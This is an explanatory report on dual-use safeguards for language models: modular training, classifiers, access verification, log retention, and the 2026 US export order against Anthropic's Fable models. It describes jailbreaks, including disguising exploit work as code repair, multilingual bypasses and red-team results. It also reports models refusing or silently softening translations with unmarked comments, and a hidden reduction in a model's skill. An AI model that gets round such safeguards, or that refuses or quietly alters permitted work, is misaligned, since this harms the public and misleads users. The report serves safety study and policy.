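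The more realistic test used a model of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models, both in the capabilities it kept and in those it removed, using a fifth of their combined training compute. Its general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. Because each of the four modules can be switched on or off, one training run can produce $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model.

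GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while a method that tried to erase the knowledge after training mostly failed. But the fine-tuning attack was weak, using only about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues had used roughly 600 times as many against a larger model. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover some of the knowledge.

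GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). A filter lets unlabelled virology text into the general data, and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of that text once it has begun to specialise, though Roland and colleagues have not confirmed this. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this result may matter more than the results with perfect labels.

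In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing subjects left larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size on those subjects. Anthropic presents this as encouraging, but Roland and colleagues add on its alignment blog that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Misuse depends on a model's absolute ability, so the trend does not show that a frontier model with its virology module removed would be safe.

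A developer may not need GRAM to get most of these benefits. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data and then added small adapters, which are extra sets of weights, each for one dual-use subject. This method did about as well as GRAM in the main test, but worse when several adapters were on at once or when labels were missing.

These experiments measured only how well a model predicted text, not whether it could help with an actual task in a laboratory. The researchers do not know whether the separation would remain after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and says it is not sure it ever will.

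Of the modules in these tests, the Lisp module is the closest to a language skill. Lisp was easy to isolate because it is rare and the researchers could remove it from the general data. A developer could perhaps do the same with Burmese, but switching off the Burmese module would shut out ordinary Burmese speakers. A module for translation alone would have to separate translation from understanding, and the overlap that Brinton and colleagues found suggests this would be difficult.

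### Tying a module to the user's authorisation

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed a way to decide during a conversation whether a user gets access to a module, such as the one for virology. Each module would have a gate, which the model would learn to open whenever it needed the module's knowledge. If a question about viral proteins opened the virology gate, the system would stop the answer unless the user had proved an affiliation with a recognised research institution. Everyday requests would not open a gate, so they would need no check.

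An attacker can easily invent a good reason for asking, but would find it harder to fake an affiliation that the institution has to confirm. AI companies already vet some customers, usually for access to a whole model. Wybitul's scheme would let them vet customers for access to each subject separately.

In GRAM, the operator chooses the modules before the conversation starts, so an unapproved user talks to a model without the virology module. In Wybitul's design, the module stays in place, and opening its gate also triggers an alarm. This protection fails if a user can get a useful answer without opening the gate, which could happen if the main part of the model had learned some virology.

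Wybitul acknowledges that the proposal would reduce privacy and might make access unequal. Researchers without an institution would presumably be among those who get less access. The proposal includes no experiment and leaves open how to verify users and where to draw the categories, so its title is overstated.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a developer could filter dual-use knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect it to a searchable database of that knowledge. Their filtered models were able to use information supplied in the prompt, which is a weakness when anyone can supply it but useful when the developer controls the source.

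### What classifiers have achieved

*Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describes the first published version of Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This is a rough estimate because the difference is only about 19 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

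Later testing showed that a classifier that checked only answers could miss harmful meanings that depended on the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built one that checks the two together. They then reduced the computation needed by running a lightweight screen on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. In the final version, the lightweight screen uses signals the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

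| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then a better classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Screen based on the model's internal signals | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

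Reading the request and answer together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of their eight target questions. This improvement did not require making the model worse at encoding or rewording text.

The costs in the table are relative to the older classifiers, not to the model. If the older classifiers cost about as much as the system that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

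The newest system's gain in protection is less certain. If it had been no stronger than the oldest, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, but by chance they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards for testers, the target questions and the models behind the classifiers also changed between the oldest system and the newest.

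The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the progress. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older type themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The newest system refused slightly more than the two before it, so its main achievement was to provide good protection with little compute.

In separate tests, the method based on internal signals flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Biologists and chemists may therefore see many more false refusals than the average customer. The target questions all concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the results may not apply to subjects where harmless and harmful requests look more alike, such as computer security.

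### Safety in more languages

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested how easily people could get around the safeguards of five advanced models in the 24 official EU languages, and how this related to the amount of material available in each language.

They proposed mandatory assessments of what models can do in each language and how vulnerable they are, and public support for developing multilingual AI. They did not recommend making models worse at the smaller languages. Their models are now out of date, but the narrower gap between languages in *ROK-FORTRESS* supports the approach. An assessment should also cover English, where Grok failed most often.

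The work on attention heads suggests an easier way to cover more languages. If a model processes the same idea similarly in Turkish and Hindi, a classifier that reads the model's internal signals might detect a dangerous subject even in languages missing from the classifier's training data. This is a conjecture, and a developer would have to check it in each language.

### Encoding, translation and obfuscation

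Removing a dangerous subject protects against all three kinds of disguise, because a model that never learned the subject can't explain it in any language or format. The other methods depend on recognising the request or the answer.

| Method | Encoding | Translation | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data or a deleted module | Works in any format | Works in any language | Works for any wording |
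| Modules tied to authorisation | Works if the gate still opens | Works if the gate still opens | Works if the gate still opens |
| Classifiers | Work on formats they can read | Work in languages they cover | Work better when they read the request and answer together |
| Multilingual safety training | Does little | Addresses it directly | Does little |

The first row has an exception. Someone who already has a dangerous document can ask a filtered model to translate or decode it, and the model may well do so. This usually adds little to what the person can do, and a classifier could still block the request if it recognised the subject.

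Classifiers are quicker to fix than training data, so classifiers and data filtering work well together. Developers can filter out training data on the few subjects where a single failure could be catastrophic and use classifiers for the rest.

### When the weights are public

Classifiers and credential checks stop working once people run a model on their own machines. Users can also switch on any module left in the model file, or fine-tune away multilingual safety training.

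Filtering and module deletion hold up better because the published file does not contain what was filtered out or deleted. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers delete dual-use modules before releasing a model's weights. Developers could then keep the full version on their own servers for approved users.

This has become more urgent as open-weight models have improved. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement of Anthropic's position, Amodei argued that rigorous testing before release should settle whether open weights help attackers more than defenders. The experiments suggest that testers should fine-tune the model on far more than half a million tokens and also give it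 relevant documents to read, since the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried failed when the researchers did both.

Even a model that passed would protect the public only until misusers could download an equally capable one with the missing subject left in.

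## How AI developers treat encoding, translation and sensitive expertise

The leading developers mostly allow encoding and translation in their products and restrict dangerous subjects instead. Their published rules depend on what a text is about, who is asking and, at OpenAI, whether the user already has the text.

### Text the user already has

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec has a small set of hard rules, which users can't override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. For example, a user can ask the model for a string of insults despite a default against abuse, but can't get help making a bomb.

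The 2025 version of the Spec distinguished between writing a text and transforming one, for example by translating or summarising it. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI prohibited sexual content involving minors completely, so the model was not supposed to translate it either. OpenAI only restricted some other content, including hazardous information and sensitive personal data, which the model could still transform if the user supplied it.

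Suppose a shopkeeper receives a letter in a language she can't read. The writer threatens to smash her windows unless she pays by Friday, and names the school her son attends. She asks a chatbot to translate the letter into English. The translation will contain a threat and private information about a child, and a crude filter might block it for either reason. But the letter already exists, and translating it does her no harm. She needs an exact version, including the deadline and the school's name, to show the police. If she asked for a threat to send back, the exception for transformations would not cover it, because the model would be writing something new.

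The letter's sender could try to use the same exception by asking a model to translate the threat into the shopkeeper's language. The text and the task would be much the same, so the model would have to infer from the conversation who was asking. The exception is also harder to defend for hazardous information, because a translation helps someone who can't read a dangerous document, though usually not much.

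Anthropic sets its limits by subject, not by language or format. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it listed three areas in which classifiers would step in: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. An outside partner sent Fable harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Each request was a single message, and a real attacker can keep trying, but the test suggests that a developer can block known jailbreaks without removing the skills they rely on.

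Microsoft has come closer to treating encoding as suspicious in itself. A 2024 version of *Content filtering*, its guide to the filters on the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service, lists requests for encoded output among the ways users attack a model. It is reasonable to treat such a request as one clue among several, but not to block it on that basis alone.

### Refused and altered translations

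Users might not get a translation even when the rules permit it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and partly because models sometimes learn something other than what their trainers intended.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news from around the world, tried using language models to translate it. *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes three problems the project found. Models refused to translate mainstream articles because the stories conflicted with the developer's values. They changed the tone, replacing "Bidenomics" with "President Biden's economic policies" and making some Kremlin statements praise the Ukrainian government. They also added their own comments, such as a sentence calling a Russian claim false, without marking them as additions.

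When a model refuses to translate a text, the reader at least knows that something is missing. Someone who can't read the original can't tell that a model has softened it, so the shopkeeper might be worse off with a polite version of her letter than with no translation. Older translation software made many mistakes, but it tried to translate whatever it received.

GDELT gives no figures, so these problems could be common or rare. Its examples suggest it tested models from around the time of Biden's presidency, and newer ones may do better. Some of the changes may be unrelated to safeguards, since a model that adds a politician's title may be imitating newspaper style.

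Filters can block a translation even when the text is harmless. Azure's filter rejected translation jobs from users of Drupal, a program for building websites. According to Drupal's *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, the cause was a sentence in Drupal's own instructions that told the model to ignore any attempt to trick it. The filter apparently classified this safeguard as an attack, and the translations worked once the sentence was removed.

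### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most powerful model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current versions, released on 9 November, share the same underlying model. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to train a weaker model for the public, and it can move a customer from one set of safeguards to the other.

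Security workers apply through a scheme that Anthropic expanded in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
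| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside company, holds these images. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use, and provide evidence of real security work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can provide a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US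 government.

These rules exclude some legitimate users. A freelancer who tests companies' defences can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover break-in tests. A firm founded six months ago may have to wait. Companies can't yet use the programme to build a product that lets their customers write prompts for the model, and people on Anthropic's free plan can't join. Established organisations have an advantage here, similar to the one banks had under the old export rules, which gave them the easiest route to strong encryption.

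Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

Biologists waited longer than security workers for access to Anthropic's most powerful models. In August 2026 Anthropic said that scientists working in biology and chemistry would have to keep using its less powerful Opus models. By the release of Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government. Only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 then, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi could not use Anthropic's best model for professional work, however good her credentials. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

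OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security workers. It also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists among the competing models on a test of hacking skills.

### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger on Fable 5 than on any earlier model.

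The cost and benefit test, applied to a single request, shows why a developer might do this. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is malicious, $H$ the harm if the misuse succeeds, $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless request and $s$ the share of blocked misusers who find a substitute. Blocking does more good than harm when

$$p\,(1-s)\,H > (1-p)\,c$$

If a misuse does 10,000 times as much harm as a mistaken block, and substitution is again 80%, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being malicious, including one that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

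The margin also makes small failures of the classifiers less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past them may only reach answers that Anthropic thought were probably harmless. Anthropic expects most jailbreaks to be of this kind.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an Opus model usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful. If it reduced that harm to a tenth in the example, and the weaker model gave a misuser no real help, the threshold would drop to about 1 in 20,000. A good fallback can therefore justify a larger margin and more mistaken blocks.

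The fallback also has risks. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Users may also not realise why their results have got worse. When Fable 5 returned in July, after the US export order forced Anthropic to withdraw it, many people thought it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside tester found that the model was unchanged but that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus.

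### How many harmless requests get blocked

Security researchers started complaining as soon as Fable came out. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it had anything to do with security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a similar backlash over the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that many users found the safeguards too broad.

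Anthropic's main figure at launch was that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't a false refusal rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests with equal and independent chances of being blocked, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is about five times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for classifiers aimed only at weapons of mass destruction, but the Fable classifiers covered much more, so a higher rate is unsurprising.

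The security company CovertSwarm objected to the average in CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*: "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job."

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology blocked so that it could release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August an updated classifier cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85% in testing. The new version was still meant to catch virology, toxicology and molecular design. So Anthropic later considered roughly 85% of the biology requests it had been sending to the weaker model safe enough for Fable. Many were everyday questions about symptoms or lab results.

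Mistakes have sometimes increased. The classifier that Anthropic added when it restored Fable 5 flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic then announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a policy change that let Fable look for flaws in software. The system card for Fable 5.1, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that Anthropic still chose a wider margin because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards triggered less often than those on Fable 5 at launch, but more often than those on Opus 5.

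The announcements also describe the same percentages differently. Anthropic first described the 85% as a fall in all biology fallbacks, then a month later as a fall in blocks on harmless elementary and medical questions. It described the 60% as both a reduction in false positives and a reduction in all interventions. If a classifier made fewer mistakes while still catching the same malicious requests, the percentage fall in false positives would differ from the percentage fall in all interventions.

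Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, so Fable effectively lost one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could do. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened, and paddo points out that these tasks involved no cybersecurity work. Some of the difference could be chance, and it can't be compared directly with the 0.7-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on a scientific research benchmark.

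### Keeping records for 30 days

Classifiers that look at one conversation can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic therefore keeps every request to Fable or Mythos and every answer for at least 30 days by default. It can keep them longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Automated systems search the records for misuse. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data it collects under this policy, and that it logs every time a person looks at it.

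Some businesses had chosen Claude partly because Anthropic would agree not to store their data. They could keep that arrangement for older models, but at first not for Fable. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts".

That makes the policy similar to exceptional access, but it generally reduces privacy less. Key escrow would have opened conversations that no outsider could otherwise read, whereas Anthropic already receives requests in readable form, so keeping a copy mainly extends the time during which someone could steal or demand it. An intruder with access to the system for one day would find about 31 days of messages instead of one, while a Clipper chip's permanent key had no such time limit.

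The risk may still be high for a hospital or a law firm. The records include the contents of messages, which are often more sensitive than a list of phone calls, and one company holds them for many customers. The Salt Typhoon break-ins showed that foreign intelligence services look for collections of records like this.

Anthropic redesigned the system in response to complaints from regulated industries. Its plan, announced in September 2026 and described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets a business keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software still scans the records, but it sends any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

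This is a little like client-side scanning, because one party decides what the software looks for in data that another party stores. But the warnings go to the customer, not to the police or, by default, to Anthropic's staff. That works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, but less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. The classifiers that check requests as they arrive still apply in that case.

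Anthropic has let eligible businesses use Fable without stored records until the new system is ready. It presumably thinks large, identifiable companies are unlikely to be the main source of misuse. The option is not available to people with personal subscriptions.

### What the companies leave out

Company reports are good evidence of what a developer has decided to block and whether it later changed its mind. They can also reveal things that outsiders would struggle to find. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it was making the model less effective at developing other frontier language models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The limits affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, and users would get no notice and no fallback.

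This was a restriction on the model's skill itself, like one a government or developer might apply to translation. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and switched to a visible fallback. A hidden restriction is worse for ordinary users than a block, because they may rely on poor work without knowing a better answer was available. If Anthropic hadn't published the policy, users would have had little chance to object.

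Anthropic's announcements about Fable don't break down mistaken blocks by language or format, so readers can't tell whether someone writing in Burmese or pasting in encoded data is blocked more often than someone writing plain English. They also omit how many people applied unsuccessfully for Mythos and how many attacks Anthropic caught only because it had kept 30 days of records. Without that last number, readers can't judge whether the loss of privacy was worthwhile.

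Developers can also be vague about the reasons for a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next level of biological risk, but complained that the company hadn't made clear what result would have counted as reaching it.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to make its safeguards look both strong and unobtrusive, and it chooses which tests to publish. It could answer much of the criticism with data it already has. It says it keeps records partly to find and reduce mistaken blocks. By checking a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests, reviewers could estimate what share were harmless, to within about three percentage points. They would need a separate sample for each language or format they wanted to compare, and they would have to read customers' messages.

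## The US export order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Officials had heard of a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards that relied on a skill programmers use every day. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model. It is the closest case yet to a test of what a government gains and loses by restricting a language model because an ordinary skill can defeat its safeguards.

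### Nineteen days

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | The White House issued an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced AI models |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department sent its order, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide |
| June 16 | Bloomberg published the order |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sued the government |
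| June 26 | The department let some partners use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifted the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 |

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

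The old encryption rules affected Americans because few companies wanted to maintain two versions of a product, whereas this order affected them because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. A company that checked passports when people signed up could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but all its customers would lose some privacy.

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 26 that Anthropic could release it to "certain trusted partners". The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the government was mainly worried about unknown users, since Anthropic had chosen each Mythos customer, while anyone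 could sign up for Fable. About 200 firms had access to Mythos before the order, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), but Anthropic described the group approved on June 26 as small.

### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had presented security work as ordinary code repair to get Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

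Anthropic privately sent the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, is more favorable to the government. It reports that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and withdraw the model.

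Many of the important facts rest on one party's account:

| Claim | Whose account it rests on |
|---|---|
| The order covered foreign nationals everywhere | Anthropic, a US official and the published letter |
| By June 12 the government had given only verbal evidence of a bypass | Anthropic |
| Researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards | CNAS, describing reports that reached officials |
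| Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass or withdraw Fable | CNAS |
| The test code contained publicly known flaws and deliberately planted ones | Moussouris |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic |
| Government testers found the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic |

The government said little publicly about its reasons, except that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced officials that someone would soon unlock Fable's more dangerous hacking abilities. On this account, officials worried less about the flaws in the report than about what those flaws suggested would follow.

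That fear had some basis. According to CNAS, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. These claims can both be true, because a jailbreak may work in long conversations and still unlock only a few behaviours. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal one eventually. But the same reasoning applies to every powerful model, so it doesn't explain why this report justified withdrawing this one.

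Anthropic's main reply was that the bypass gave its users nothing new, which would mean that foreign hackers lost no capabilities when Fable became unavailable. It found that many less capable models could also identify the flaws in the report, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

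These tests covered only the flaws that the Amazon researchers used, and Moussouris's description suggests that those were fairly easy to find. Anthropic concluded that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but a technique that works on easy code might also work on code whose flaws only a model as strong as Mythos could find. To settle this, someone would have to try the same technique on much harder code and compare the results with those of weaker models. Anthropic has not described such a test.

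Moussouris objected to calling the behaviour a bypass. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it works. She argued that a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She had seen a similar problem before, as one of the American experts who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar control on intrusion software. Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed and pointed out that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

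She is right about the skill, but the behaviour was still a bypass. It fell within the safety margin of Anthropic's classifiers, and the company calls it a borderline case that the classifiers should have caught. A test that proves a flaw exists can also give an attacker a starting point for exploiting it, even if defenders write such tests every day.

Some people suspected that the government had motives other than security. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner as saying that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about the order. However, two weeks after the order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. This suggests that officials were worried about security, although OpenAI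 received a request rather than an order.

Fable also compared well with its rivals in a later independent test. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get four frontier models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It did not get past the safeguards on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it got past those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI published these results in late July, so the version of Fable it tested may have had stronger safeguards than the one that worried officials. A model with weak safeguards may be less dangerous than a well-guarded one if it is much worse at hacking.

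### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, without removing or weakening Fable's ability to repair code. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier works in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the rate as 99.9%, which would mean an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get through than at 99%.

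The classifier also caused more false refusals in ordinary coding, so defenders bore part of the burden of the settlement. In a July post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" and argued that flaws remain even when a model becomes worse at finding them.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. So for the cases in the Amazon report, the fix may only redirect users to a model that works just as well. The classifier prevents misuse only if users could also have used the technique to get help that Opus cannot give. In that case, the government had more reason to worry than Anthropic admits. Otherwise, the classifier's main benefit was helping to restore access to the models.

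Anthropic also announced several commitments to the government:

- Officials will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
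- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the export order. Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Wingrove and Metz reported after the partial approval that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the June 2 executive order had made government review voluntary.

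Anthropic also started a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks that affect Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme unusually transparent, because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay researchers for their reports, and the programme excludes jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes altogether.

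### How to grade a jailbreak

The two sides had no common standard for judging how serious the bypass was. In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A more detailed draft from Anthropic in July turned the criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

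Reviewers score a jailbreak on each criterion and add up the scores. The reported bypass might score as follows, if Anthropic's and Moussouris's descriptions are correct:

| Criterion | What it measures | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero | Weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Low to medium | It found several flaws but did not unlock a wide range of attacks |
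| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Low to medium | The researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | High | Moussouris and the press described it within days |

Under the draft rules, the bypass would be rated CJS-0 if it scored zero for capability gain, no matter how widely known it was. If reviewers found even a small gain, the other three scores would count and the public technique could rate much higher. The rating therefore depends on the comparison with weaker models, and Anthropic's published evidence on that comparison is incomplete.

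Anthropic illustrates the importance of that comparison with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal, but the same finding today would not help them, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

The draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's final level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix. A bypass that relied on translation or code repair could fit that description. Reviewers could then rate it as more urgent, but the draft doesn't call for removing the capability.

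A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores and can influence them by choosing the comparison models. CNAS proposed that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing body) do the grading instead. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. CNAS's four criteria are similar to Anthropic's but also cover whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out by itself. That distinction would have been useful here, since a model that can be tricked into one answer is less dangerous than one that will keep working on an attack for hours.

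By November 2026 the idea had spread from Anthropic to the wider industry. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a jailbreak rating system that considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The new system was still a proposal, and a voluntary score would not stop a government from acting on its own assessment.

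### Whether access to a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over dual-use exports. The department can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that particular transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic applied to all foreigners worldwide.

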